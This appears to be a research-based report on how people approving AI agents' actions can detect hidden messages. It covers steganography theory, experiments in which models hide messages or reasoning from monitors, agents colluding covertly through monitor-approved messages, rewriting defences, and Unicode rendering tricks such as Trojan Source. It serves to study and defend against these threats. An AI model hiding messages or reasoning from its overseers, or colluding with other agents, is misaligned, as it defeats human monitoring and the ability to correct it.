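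Agents also have to ask for approval at the right moment. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in 1,980 recorded sessions of customer service agents instructed to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the sessions. In the collection of chained attacks, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 0.6% of cases, because the attacks worked by not returning to the user at that point.

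The researchers also recommend that each approval cover one specific action, such as paying a set amount to a named payee. If an approval covers a whole type of action, a user who agrees to pay one supplier also approves every later payment in the session.

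## Steganography: what a careful reader can detect in principle

An approver may know everything an agent did before it wrote an email and still not know whether the email's wording carries a hidden message. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s and worked out limits on how well any reader could detect such a message.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described the prisoners' problem, which he published in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape but can communicate only through messengers who work for the warden. The warden delivers their letters if he can read everything in them and it seems innocent, so the prisoners try to hide the plan in letters he will pass.

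In an approval system, the agent is the prisoner who writes, the recipient is the prisoner who reads, and the approver is the warden. The recipient could be an attacker who has hijacked the agent, a second agent, or the same model in a later session. Simmons's warden delivered the letters because he hoped to slip in a forgery. An approver also has a reason to let most messages through, since the agent can't work without them.

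The prisoners expected forgeries, so they insisted on adding a code to each letter to prove who had written it. In a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that they could give up some of this protection to make room for a hidden message. With a 100-bit code, for example, they might use 30 bits for the message and keep 70 for proof of identity. The visible letter would stay the same, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the code.

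### Measuring the difference

A hidden message is detectable only if it makes some texts more or less likely than they would otherwise be. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this difference with relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that an innocent writer produces the text x, Q(x) is the probability that a writer hiding a message produces it, and the sum is over all possible texts. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if D is zero.

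Suppose half of an agent's innocent emails open with "Hi" and half with "Hello", but 60% of its emails with hidden messages open with "Hi" and 40% with "Hello". If the emails are otherwise the same, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats.

### The best possible detector

Any detector that sees only the text has to flag some texts and pass the rest. Call the set of flagged texts A. The false alarm rate is P(A), the chance that an innocent text is in the set. The miss rate is 1 − Q(A), the chance that a message-carrying text is outside it. Adding them gives:

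false alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

The best detector chooses A to make Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible. The largest possible value is called the total variation distance, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows that it can't exceed √(D/2). Therefore:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the square root of D/2 is 0.1, so the false alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.9. Flagging texts at random gives a total of 1, so even the best detector is only slightly better. If it wrongly flags 5% of innocent emails, it misses at least 85% of emails with hidden messages, whereas random flagging would miss 95%. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its classifier on ordinary tool calls, the best detector would miss at least 89.6%.

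This limit applies to a person, a language model and any other software, however long they take. In the greeting example, a detector that flags every email opening with "Hi" comes very close to the limit, with a false alarm rate of 50% and a miss rate of 40%.

However, evidence accumulates over many messages. If the messages are independent, their D values add, so 100 emails with a D of 0.02 each have a combined D of 2, and the formula no longer rules out a perfect detector. In the greeting example, a reader could flag any batch of 100 emails in which more than 55 open with "Hi". This would wrongly flag about 14% of innocent batches and miss about 18% of batches with hidden content. An approver who judges one email at a time cannot combine evidence in this way.

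A sender can respond by hiding less in each message. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, describes a trade-off between how much a hidden channel carries and how easy it is to detect. He predicts that below some rate no detector that sees only outward behaviour will beat chance, although he hasn't yet measured that rate. Even a very slow channel could do harm. In one of his examples, agents from competing firms secretly agree on who will win a contract, which takes only three bits if there are eight bidders.

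Ghanem also points out that an agent can communicate through the timing and order of its tool calls as well as through its words. An approver who checks only the text of an email wouldn't see those signals.

### Natural wording isn't proof of innocence

Cachin's measure depends on how often texts occur, not on how natural any one of them sounds. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) points out that fluent text can still be detectable. Clumsy text can also be undetectable, since it may be quite normal for a particular writer.

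*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a tension between making text seem natural to a reader and making it statistically inconspicuous. One likely reason is that real writing contains plenty of odd word choices, so text that always uses the most expected word is too regular. Software might detect this in a long document, but a person reading for sense would probably find the document well written.

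Some systems avoid the conflict by leaving the distribution unchanged. The survey cites a 2023 proof by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues of the conditions under which a system is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, meaning that D is zero and no test of the text alone can beat guessing. These systems require the exact distribution of innocent text, which is difficult to determine for human writing. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If an approver treats whatever the model would normally write as innocent, software with access to those probabilities has the distribution it needs.

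### What Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved

Hidden messages can escape detection without perfect security if the warden has limited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved that two parties can hide messages so that a warden with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of distinguishing their communication from innocent communication. This holds even if the warden can collect as many innocent samples as he has time for and choose the hidden messages himself before trying to tell whether they are there.

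The proof rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.
- The sender and recipient already share a secret key.
- The channel always leaves some choice. However the text has gone so far, no possible next block of it has a probability of one half or more.
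- The sender can draw fresh samples of innocent text that continue from any given point, as many times as needed.

Hopper and colleagues call the source of samples the weakest part of their systems in practice. A person serving as the source probably can't write the same reply many times without being influenced by earlier attempts. A language model comes much closer to the ideal because software can restart it from the same point any number of times. The assumption that looked least realistic in 2002 has therefore become easier to meet. How well models can hide messages without such software is a separate, empirical question.

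Defenders can make more use of the fact that hiding a message requires a choice of outputs. An email can say the same thing in many ways, but a field that accepts only "yes" or "no" leaves little room for a hidden message, which is one reason to limit what an agent can send.

*Public-Key Steganography*, a later paper, extends the approach to parties who share no secret, so the recipient could be a stranger. Cachin's model doesn't allow this, because it assumes a warden with unlimited computing power.

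Researchers disagree about whether secure steganography requires one-way functions. Hopper and colleagues concluded in 2002 that it exists if and only if one-way functions exist, and a later version of *Provably Secure Steganography* also calls them a necessary condition. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) dispute this in the subtitle of *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, "Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply ...". The dispute does not reassure approvers, because it only concerns whether hiding messages might be possible under even weaker assumptions.

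A warden can also change the letters before delivering them. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden message. Hopper and colleagues proved that a hidden message can survive limited changes, though they thought their most general method impractical. But a warden who replaces each letter with an entirely new one destroys anything hidden in it. An approver could do the same by rewriting every email from scratch, but would have to work out what the email needed to say.

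### Nobody has an agreed sample of innocent text

Cachin's test requires knowing what innocent text looks like. A digital camera's physical properties largely determine what its innocent photographs look like, so an investigator can take more pictures with the same camera and compare them with the suspect one.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that there is no equivalent set of innocent samples for language models. They focus mainly on the reasoning that models write out before answering. To collect innocent samples of this reasoning, a researcher would first have to know which samples contain hidden messages, which is what the test is supposed to determine. Samples from another model don't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

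The same difficulty applies to an agent's emails. People's emails differ from the agent's for innocent reasons. Emails from an earlier version of the agent may differ because an update changed its style, and nobody can be sure that they contained no hidden content.

Researchers often ask a second model whether a text seems suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check can miss hidden content that looks ordinary and flag odd text that is a harmless result of training. They cite strange wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could be hidden content or a by-product of training.

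In a controlled test, a defender can avoid the problem by running agents that are not hiding anything and using their behaviour as the baseline. Ghanem proposes to calibrate his detector this way, with a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. This is reasonable for a test, but a company would still have to show that its agents behave the same way in real use as in the test.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues instead suggest looking at how much a message helps different readers. If it contains hidden useful information, a recipient who knows the code should benefit more than an equally capable reader who doesn't. They call the second reader the sentinel.

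The test gives both readers the same task, first without the message and then with it. Each reader's gain is the improvement in its score. The steganographic gap is the difference between the gains:

gap = recipient's gain − comparison reader's gain

The normalised gap divides this by the recipient's gain:

normalised gap = 1 − (comparison reader's gain / recipient's gain)

Suppose both readers answer 50% of questions correctly without the message. With it, the recipient answers 90% correctly and the comparison reader 54%. Their gains are 40 and 4 points, so the gap is 36 points. The normalised gap is 36/40, or 0.9, which means that 90% of the recipient's gain was unavailable to the comparison reader.

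The test can work even on a perfectly secure message, because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual. Its result depends on how useful the hidden content is, so one bit that settles an important decision can produce a large gap, while a long but useless message may produce none.

Anwar and colleagues also show how their measure relates to Cachin's. If the task is to tell whether a message contains anything hidden, and the recipient always knows, the normalised gap equals 1 minus the total variation distance. With a D of 0.02, the gap would be at least 0.9.

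### How the comparison worked in experiments

In the first experiments, the researchers planted the codes themselves. In one, they used a simple cipher to encode a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the comparison reader. For a reader with the same abilities as the recipient, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them encoded.

They also trained models to use private code words while keeping track of coin flips. The gap was 0.92 when the comparison reader knew none of the code words, 0.29 when it had been trained on a smaller set, and about zero when both readers were the same model.

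A stronger model wasn't always a better comparison reader. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, other GPT-4.1 models recovered more of the hidden content than GPT-5 models did. Related models may share tendencies that help them decode each other's output, or the newer models' safety training may have made them less likely to attempt the decoding.

In another experiment, a model learned to convey a loan decision through the tone of a summary. The researchers found no positive gap between the two readers. Both reached about 88% accuracy with the summary, so any capable model could read the signal. A busy approver might still overlook it, but a second model could find it if someone asked the right question.

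These tests show that the measure gives sensible results when the answer is known. They don't provide the miss rate or false alarm rate that an approver would need for unknown codes in an agent's everyday messages.

### Rewriting the message

The researchers also tested whether rewriting removes hidden content. They trained models to hide one fact about a loan applicant in a summary, using six codes. Two codes relied on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning, such as which facts the summary included or how it presented them. A second model then rewrote the summaries, either lightly or with instructions to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the recipient still reached the right decision. A recipient would be right 50% of the time by guessing and about 70% of the time by using only the applicant's finances.

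| Where the code was | Before rewriting | After light rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Neither rewrite did much against codes based on meaning, and it's hard to see how one could, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves anything hidden in it.

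Aggressive rewriting also damaged the visible content in 16% of the sampled summaries. In one, it changed an applicant's annual expenses to monthly expenses but left the figure the same, a twelvefold error. An approver who relied on automatic rewriting would have to check the new version for mistakes like this.

Comparing readers worked better, showing a gap of 27 to 52 points for all six codes before rewriting. But the researchers knew what the hidden fact was for and chose a task that depended on it. Codes that models develop on their own may also be less tidy and easier to disrupt by rewriting.

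In its own test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one copy of an earlier model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version, then compared their scores. Similar scores would suggest that the reasoning contained no important hidden code. Anwar and colleagues object that a code might have survived the rewording, and that a lower score might only mean the rewording had damaged the reasoning.

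### Choosing the task and the comparison reader

The gap reveals only hidden content that helps with the chosen task. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, so an auditor who tried only that task would have found nothing. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being tested.

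Anwar and colleagues recommend choosing tasks based on the harms the auditor is worried about. They prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden message affects none of them. Adding tasks can shrink the range of messages that escape detection but can't eliminate it.

The choice of comparison reader matters just as much. A reader less capable than the recipient may gain less from a message that hides nothing, and the gap will be a false alarm. With one of the formatting codes, the comparison reader scored 48% because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, it scored 65%, and much of the apparent gap disappeared. Testing several readers of different abilities helps to distinguish a hidden message from a weak reader.

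A recipient that knows about the test could also deliberately perform badly when using the message. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do correctly if the recipient doesn't know which comparison reader it has to match. They are more worried about delay, because a message may be useless during the test and become useful only after the recipient learns something else.

### When the approver has only the text

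Someone approving an outgoing email usually can't run this comparison, because it requires giving the same message to the suspected recipient in a safe environment and observing the result. A company can do this if the recipient is one of its own agents, but not if the recipient is an unknown person.

That leaves the text, and finding nothing suspicious in it may be only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Suppose one email in 1,000 carries a hidden message and D is 0.02. With the best detector that has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of a hidden message would fall to about one in 1,100 for an email that passed and rise to about one in 330 for one that was flagged, so neither result should change many decisions.

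An approver can't treat the email as an opaque action either, because software can't distinguish an email containing a well-hidden message from the rest in order to flag it. An approver worried about hidden messages can instead ask whether this agent, given what it has read, should be able to send free text to this recipient at all.

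## How well language models hide messages

Hopper and colleagues' proof assumes that software controls how the text is written. An agent writing an email usually has no such software and must rely on its own skill with words, so researchers have to test how well it can hide information. The results depend heavily on whether the model is hiding a fact it already knows or trying to work something out in secret.

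### Three abilities

Suppose an agent negotiating with a supplier knows the highest price its company will pay. It could secretly tell the supplier that price through the wording of an ordinary email about delivery dates. The agent already knows the price when it starts writing, so it only has to hide it.

The agent could also reason in a code that people can notice but can't read. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this agent's reasoning might look like a string of unrelated words. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to reason in a simple cipher without making its answers worse.

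Hidden reasoning is harder to spot because the text seems to be about something else. The notes would read like a comparison of delivery dates, but the agent would be using them to plan how to get the supplier a better deal. To do this, it has to read back each hidden step and use it in the next one while still appearing to compare dates.

Hidden messages matter most to someone approving actions, because approving an email that contains one also delivers the message. A visible code in an outgoing email is less of a threat, since the approver can see that it's opaque and refuse it. The agent's reasoning can mislead only an approver who reads it. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from its classifier, so innocent-looking notes can't affect the classifier's decision. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that typically read the reasoning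 as well as the actions, and hidden reasoning could mislead these monitors.

### The first signs, in 2025

In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* that leading models could pass hidden messages, but their evidence for hidden reasoning was much weaker. They asked GPT-4.5 to track which of two directions was correct through up to 12 moves while hiding its working in an innocent-looking answer. It got the final direction right about 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% when it was not told to hide any working and 50% for guessing.

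Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, repeated this test on seven models of similar ability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They found that the comparison was flawed because the instructions for hiding also explained the tracking task more fully than the comparison prompt did. Adding only that explanation to the comparison prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models, at least as much as the original gain.

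Two models still did slightly better with one of the hiding methods, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger test. But when the researchers decoded the supposedly hidden content, it was right no more often than chance. The instructions may have helped by making the models take the task one move at a time.

### Hiding a message is much easier than hiding reasoning

Schulz and colleagues then compared all three abilities. In a typical test of hidden reasoning, a model answers an ordinary question while following a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups that are then moved around. The model must also record the ball's position after every move in its answer, using a rule that usually affects only the formatting. In the message test, the researchers supply the positions, so the model only has to hide them. In the visible code test, the model has no ordinary question to answer.

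The researchers switched off the models' usual written reasoning, so the models could write only in their answers. They chose the shell game because, in theory, a model can't track a long enough series of cup moves without writing down the steps. Models can work out simpler sequences, such as running totals, without writing down the steps.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, was not given the rule and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for whether anything seemed out of place. In a check of this monitor, at least 94% of ordinary answers scored 3 or lower, compared with at most 15% of answers with conspicuous insertions. A low score means only that a capable reader noticed nothing odd. A monitor given the rule could have read most of the hidden content.

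The researchers first prompted eight models with the rule and some worked examples. Several models could hide the supplied positions accurately without looking suspicious. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, recorded 87% of them correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2. In the hidden reasoning test, almost every model was either accurate or inconspicuous, but not both. Models typically recorded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than chance. They had probably worked out those first few silently and copied them into the answer, which is passing a message rather than hidden reasoning.

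The researchers next used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. They rewarded one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for accurate recording and, when the task involved hiding something, for keeping the monitor's suspicion low. It learned the visible code almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it was only 69% accurate on a task where guessing would score 50%. It scored below 60% when it could design its own hiding method, so the low accuracy probably wasn't due to the researchers' choice of method.

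The last approach was fine-tuning on examples that contained the hidden content. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly. For the running total, the models added up nine numbers and recorded only the remainder after dividing by three.

| Model | Running total: message | Running total: hidden reasoning | Cups: message | Cups: hidden reasoning |
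|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models learned hidden reasoning in six of the eleven cases, and learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning to hide a message. Learning the visible code never took more than 200 steps. Two of the five failures are weak evidence that the models could not learn hidden reasoning, because the researchers stopped those runs at twice the number of steps needed for messages, and every successful run took longer. The other three runs continued to about ten times the number needed for messages.

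Progress could also be sudden. On the running total, Qwen got no complete sequences right until step 4,300 and fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer who tested the model at step 9,000 would have thought it was far from learning the skill.

Schulz and colleagues suspect the task is difficult because the model has to read its last hidden result, calculate the next one, hide it, and write a sensible answer all at once. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits what happened when they made the visible answer easier to write.

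### A task that makes hiding convenient

The exception was a repetitive task with many arbitrary choices, which could carry hidden values without making the visible answer worse. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine prompted models to succeed. After tracking a hidden value through 24 changes, it gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it couldn't write anything down. Within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model reached 100% accuracy on a shorter version of the task.

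The researchers then rewarded only the final hidden answer, not the working that led to it. This is closer to real training, where nobody would deliberately reward hidden working. The smaller Qwen model didn't learn the task in 40 training steps, but a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, got every final answer right by step 30. It had also learned to record all the hidden working correctly, because that helped it reach the answer. However, its instructions still included the hiding rule, and the monitor gave its answers a fairly high average suspicion score of 5.2.

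To check that models were using the values they had hidden, the researchers replaced one with a wrong value and let the model continue. In the two successful reinforcement learning runs, 84% and 71% of the later values were consistent with the wrong one. The models were therefore mostly relying on the hidden values rather than silently working out the answer without them.

Schulz and colleagues warn that agents' work is also full of arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable in a program. A coding agent may therefore have more room for hidden reasoning than the results on ordinary questions suggest.

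### Messages that a monitor approved

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a partner agent could still recover a confidential value from messages a monitor had approved one by one. It did so 98.8% of the time, against 25% by chance.

A 25% chance of guessing correctly means there were four possible values, so each message conveyed at most two bits. At that rate, sending a 20-byte password would take 80 messages. But one message could reveal to a supplier which of four price ranges a company would accept.

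### Rewriting messages before delivery

A company that can't detect hidden messages could have another model rewrite every message before delivery. As Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries showed, this works better against codes in the wording than against codes in the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) explains that changing a word can corrupt part of a message hidden in the wording, but that a reliable defence requires substantial rewriting.

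In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that when messages were hidden in a text's meaning, ordinary rewriting left 30% to 99% of them fully recoverable, depending on the model and the questions. Rewriting aimed at the particular hiding method cut recovery by 58 to 72 percentage points but did not eliminate it, and it requires a defender to know or guess what to look for.

The effect of rewriting also depends on when it starts. When Dineen and colleagues had a separate model rewrite messages between agents that had already learned to communicate covertly, recovery fell from 98.8% to 45%. Three new pairs whose messages were all rewritten from the first exchange still learned to communicate, reaching 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% for matching pairs without rewriting. Three pairs is a small sample, but this test is more realistic because a company would normally have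 its defence in place from the start. The 45% figure therefore probably overstates how well rewriting would work after months of use.

Rewriting can also expose hidden content instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword text so that a reader who didn't know the code could use the hidden information almost as well as the recipient, nearly closing the steganographic gap. This would help an approver more, because it would show what the message contained. But the training required access to a recipient that already knew the code, and the hidden information was only the result of some coin flips. Giving the reader without the code more time to reason also helped it work out the code words, so a slower second look at a suspicious message may be worthwhile.

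### Content that has to stay exact

As with the loan summaries, some of the rewrites in Dineen and colleagues' tests altered facts, for example by saying that someone was actively reviewing logs that the original had described as available. Factual errors alone don't explain the drop in recovery, though. In 28 of the 160 cases, the original message matched the public report and the rewrite kept its facts. The recipient recovered the confidential value from all 28 of these originals but from only 12 of their rewrites.

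Some text still works after substantial rewording. In Zhou and May's tests, models reached the right answer from rewritten reasoning only about one percentage point less often than from the original. But changing one character in an account number, file path or command can send money to the wrong person or delete the wrong folder.

No published study seems to have tested rewriting as a defence for code. An ordinary code formatter can standardise spacing and line breaks, usually without changing what the program does. This should remove anything hidden in the layout, but it leaves names and comments unchanged. Renaming everything would remove more, but it would make the code harder to read and could break other programs that rely on those names.

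A language model could rewrite the whole program, but someone would then have to review and test the new version, and the tests would show only that it behaves correctly in the cases they cover. Compressed and encrypted files are even less suitable for rewriting, because changing their contents directly would usually make them unusable.

Rewriting is therefore most practical for routine prose, such as status updates, where software can check that names and figures haven't changed. It should also happen before approval, so that the approver sees the version that the recipient will get.

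### From tests to ordinary use

Telling a model to hide a message tests whether it is able to, not whether it would do so unprompted. Failure can be more informative than success, because a model that can't learn hidden reasoning with substantial help is less likely to pick it up by accident. Schulz and colleagues gave the models in their experiments clear instructions, simple hidden tasks and plenty of feedback.

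However, the researchers tested leading models only by prompting them and used the stronger training methods mostly on smaller models. The more capable models were also the ones that learned hidden reasoning on the convenient task. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.5. Claude models are missing from most of the prompting tests because they often refused to hide anything, so those tests couldn't measure whether they were able to.

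Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a model in ordinary use. They suggest this may be because current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, because models don't control their written reasoning well enough, or because the skill is hard to learn.

Their experiments support the third explanation, but there are reasons to doubt that the first two will keep holding. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that such accidents can make a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, misleading. It also warns that later models could inherit the problem if their training starts from the affected reasoning. This doesn't show that any Claude model hides its reasoning, but it does mean that training can affect the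 reasoning despite a policy of leaving it alone.

Models are also gaining more control over what they write. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models do this in actual use, so the finding is only evidence of ability. Taylor and colleagues say in AISI's technical report that some of the properties that make agents easier to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

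The lack of observed cases may also reflect limited testing. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Even a thorough search could miss cases, because there are limits to what any reader can detect.

A model may not need to hide its reasoning if it can do the work without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra showed no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. The difficulty of hiding reasoning is therefore reassuring mainly for plans that are too long or complicated for a model to work out silently, and that limit is rising.

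The evidence on hidden messages comes from conditions closer to ordinary use. In their main test, Dineen and colleagues did not give the agents a code or tell them to hide anything. The sender was told to keep a value confidential, but the agents scored only when the recipient acted correctly on that value, and they learned after each of 60 rounds whether they had succeeded. When the recipient read the same messages without its history of those rounds, it got 26.2% right, about the same as guessing. Success also depended on which model sent the messages. Two OpenAI models established communication in all ten of their games, while a third stayed near chance and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten.

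An approver therefore has more reason to worry about two agents that work together every day towards a shared target than about one email to a stranger. But a stranger may already know the code if an attacker has tampered with the model. Further training can undo such tampering. In the paraphrasing study above, researchers trained two small models to hide messages, then trained them further on ordinary helpful answers. The share of hidden bits that came out correctly fell from 96% to 65% after about 1,500 examples, and to 50%, the same as guessing, after 7,000. A company that trains its own copy of a model might remove a planted code this way without knowing it was there, but most companies use models as the developer supplies them.

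## Showing the approver the real action

Approvers can use decoded text, provenance labels and scan results only if the approval prompt displays them. Rendering, the step that turns the real action into what the approver sees, can also introduce errors, because even plain text doesn't always look the same on screen as what the machine processes.

### Five levels of rendering

Suppose an agent wants to move some invoices into an archive folder. It asks to run a command that decodes this block and runs the result:

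```
bXYgaW52b2ljZXMvKi5wZGYgYXJjaGl2ZS8=
```

The lowest level of rendering shows the literal text. This is accurate, but most approvers would have to accept or reject a command they can't read.

The next level marks any characters that are invisible or that change the order of the text. This block has none, so the approver learns that the machine will receive exactly the characters on the screen.

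At the third level, the prompt shows the decoded content, `mv invoices/*.pdf archive/`. An approver who knows the command line can see that it moves every PDF from `invoices` to `archive`, and can compare that with what they asked for.

The fourth level lists the effects in plain words. The command moves PDF files within the project, may replace files with the same names, and sends nothing over the network. Someone who has never used a command line can use this list to decide whether to approve the command. It may also help experienced approvers, because the command's text doesn't show that `mv` normally replaces existing files without asking.

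The highest level shows the result of a preview or trial run, for example that the command would move 37 files and replace two, `march.pdf` and `april.pdf`. The approver can then decide whether those two files matter.

| Level | What the approver can decide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literal text | Whether they recognise the command | The text may be encoded or look different from what the machine reads |
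| Visible characters | Whether the text on the screen is the text that will run | They may not understand it |
| Decoded content | Whether the command fits the request | Its effects may depend on other files |
| List of effects | Whether any effect is unacceptable | The analysis may have missed one |
| Preview or trial run | Whether this particular result is acceptable | The real run may turn out differently |

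Each level relies on more software than the one below it, so it can be wrong in more ways. A prompt should therefore let the approver open the lower levels too, particularly if a language model wrote the list of effects.

A trial run is better evidence than a preview. Many tools can list what they would do, but the tool itself produces the list, so it helps more against mistakes than against sabotage. A trial run in an isolated copy lets other software observe what the tool does. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a report from such a run kept the strict approver from blocking most of the safe tasks. But some actions have no useful trial run. Sending an email inside an isolated copy wouldn't show what the recipient will do with it, so the approver has to judge the address, the text and the attachments.

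### Text that people and machines read differently

Software stores text as a sequence of numbers, one or more per character, in the order a machine reads them. Screens usually show the characters in the same order. But Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, includes invisible characters that control text direction. One of these can make the stored letters `abc` appear as `cba`.

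In 2021, *Trojan Source*, by the Cambridge researchers Boucher and Anderson, showed that an attacker can place such characters in program code so that a reviewer sees a sensible program while the computer runs a different one. It gives working examples in 12 languages, including Bash, which agents often use to run commands. A reviewer can't catch this by reading carefully, because the difference doesn't appear on the screen.

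Lookalike letters can also hide what code does. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) describes a short program that appears to fill a whole table with zeros. It fills only the diagonal, because one `i` is a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as the Latin one.

People who write in Hebrew or Arabic need the direction characters, so banning them would create a problem for those users. A ban also wouldn't be enough, because code can be misleading without these characters. In another of the Consortium's examples, which contains none of them, a loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. The stored order is the reverse, so the loop does nothing.

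The Consortium instead recommends that editors and review tools arrange code according to its structure, so that a quoted phrase can't rearrange the code around it. It also recommends warnings for names that mix alphabets, and tools that remove unnecessary direction characters and insert the correct ones. According to the Unicode Consortium (2023), the expert group behind these recommendations first improved the core Unicode rules in September 2022. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson also want languages to reject comments and quoted text in which a direction character has no matching end marker.

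Code-hosting sites have mostly added warnings. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced one for characters that change text direction, and Atlassian highlights these characters in Bitbucket, Jira and Confluence. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a broader warning for hidden text, noting that AI in particular may interpret it differently from how it appears. An agent can read an instruction in a file that looks empty to the person supervising the agent.

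Neither GitHub warning covers lookalike letters, which are fully visible. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, showed that swapping one letter in a web address for a lookalike creates a different address that reviewers can hardly tell from the original. His project now checks for this automatically. In *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), he reports that GitHub told him it was working on a fix.

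GitHub tells readers to open a suspicious file in an editor that displays hidden characters. An approver in the middle of other work is unlikely to do that, so an approval prompt should mark the characters where they occur. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested the Model Context Protocol's feature for asking users questions with a 521-character message, most of which was blank or text-direction characters. The software passed the message on unchanged, leaving the receiving application to deal with it, though the protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode. The approval card in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, replaces invisible characters with visible codes and limits the length of the text.

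### What you see is what you sign

When someone signs a document electronically, the signature covers the stored data, not the picture on the screen. If the two differ, the person has signed something they never saw. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed data.

Hardware wallets apply this to cryptocurrency. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's signing key and has its own screen. Even an attacker who controls the owner's computer and its display should not be able to change what the wallet displays.

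In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the exchange Bybit. According to Index.vn's *Ethereum launches Clear Signing to replace unreadable transaction prompts*, North Korea's Lazarus Group exploited the interface of Safe Wallet, the software Bybit used to approve transfers. The signers approved a malicious transfer that their screens misrepresented, and Bybit's chief executive couldn't fully verify the details before signing.

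A second screen solves this only if people can understand what it shows. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that people often have to confirm transactions from low-level data that is accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise, a practice known as blind signing. Even if the second screen is trustworthy, the only account the signer can understand may then come from a computer they can't trust.

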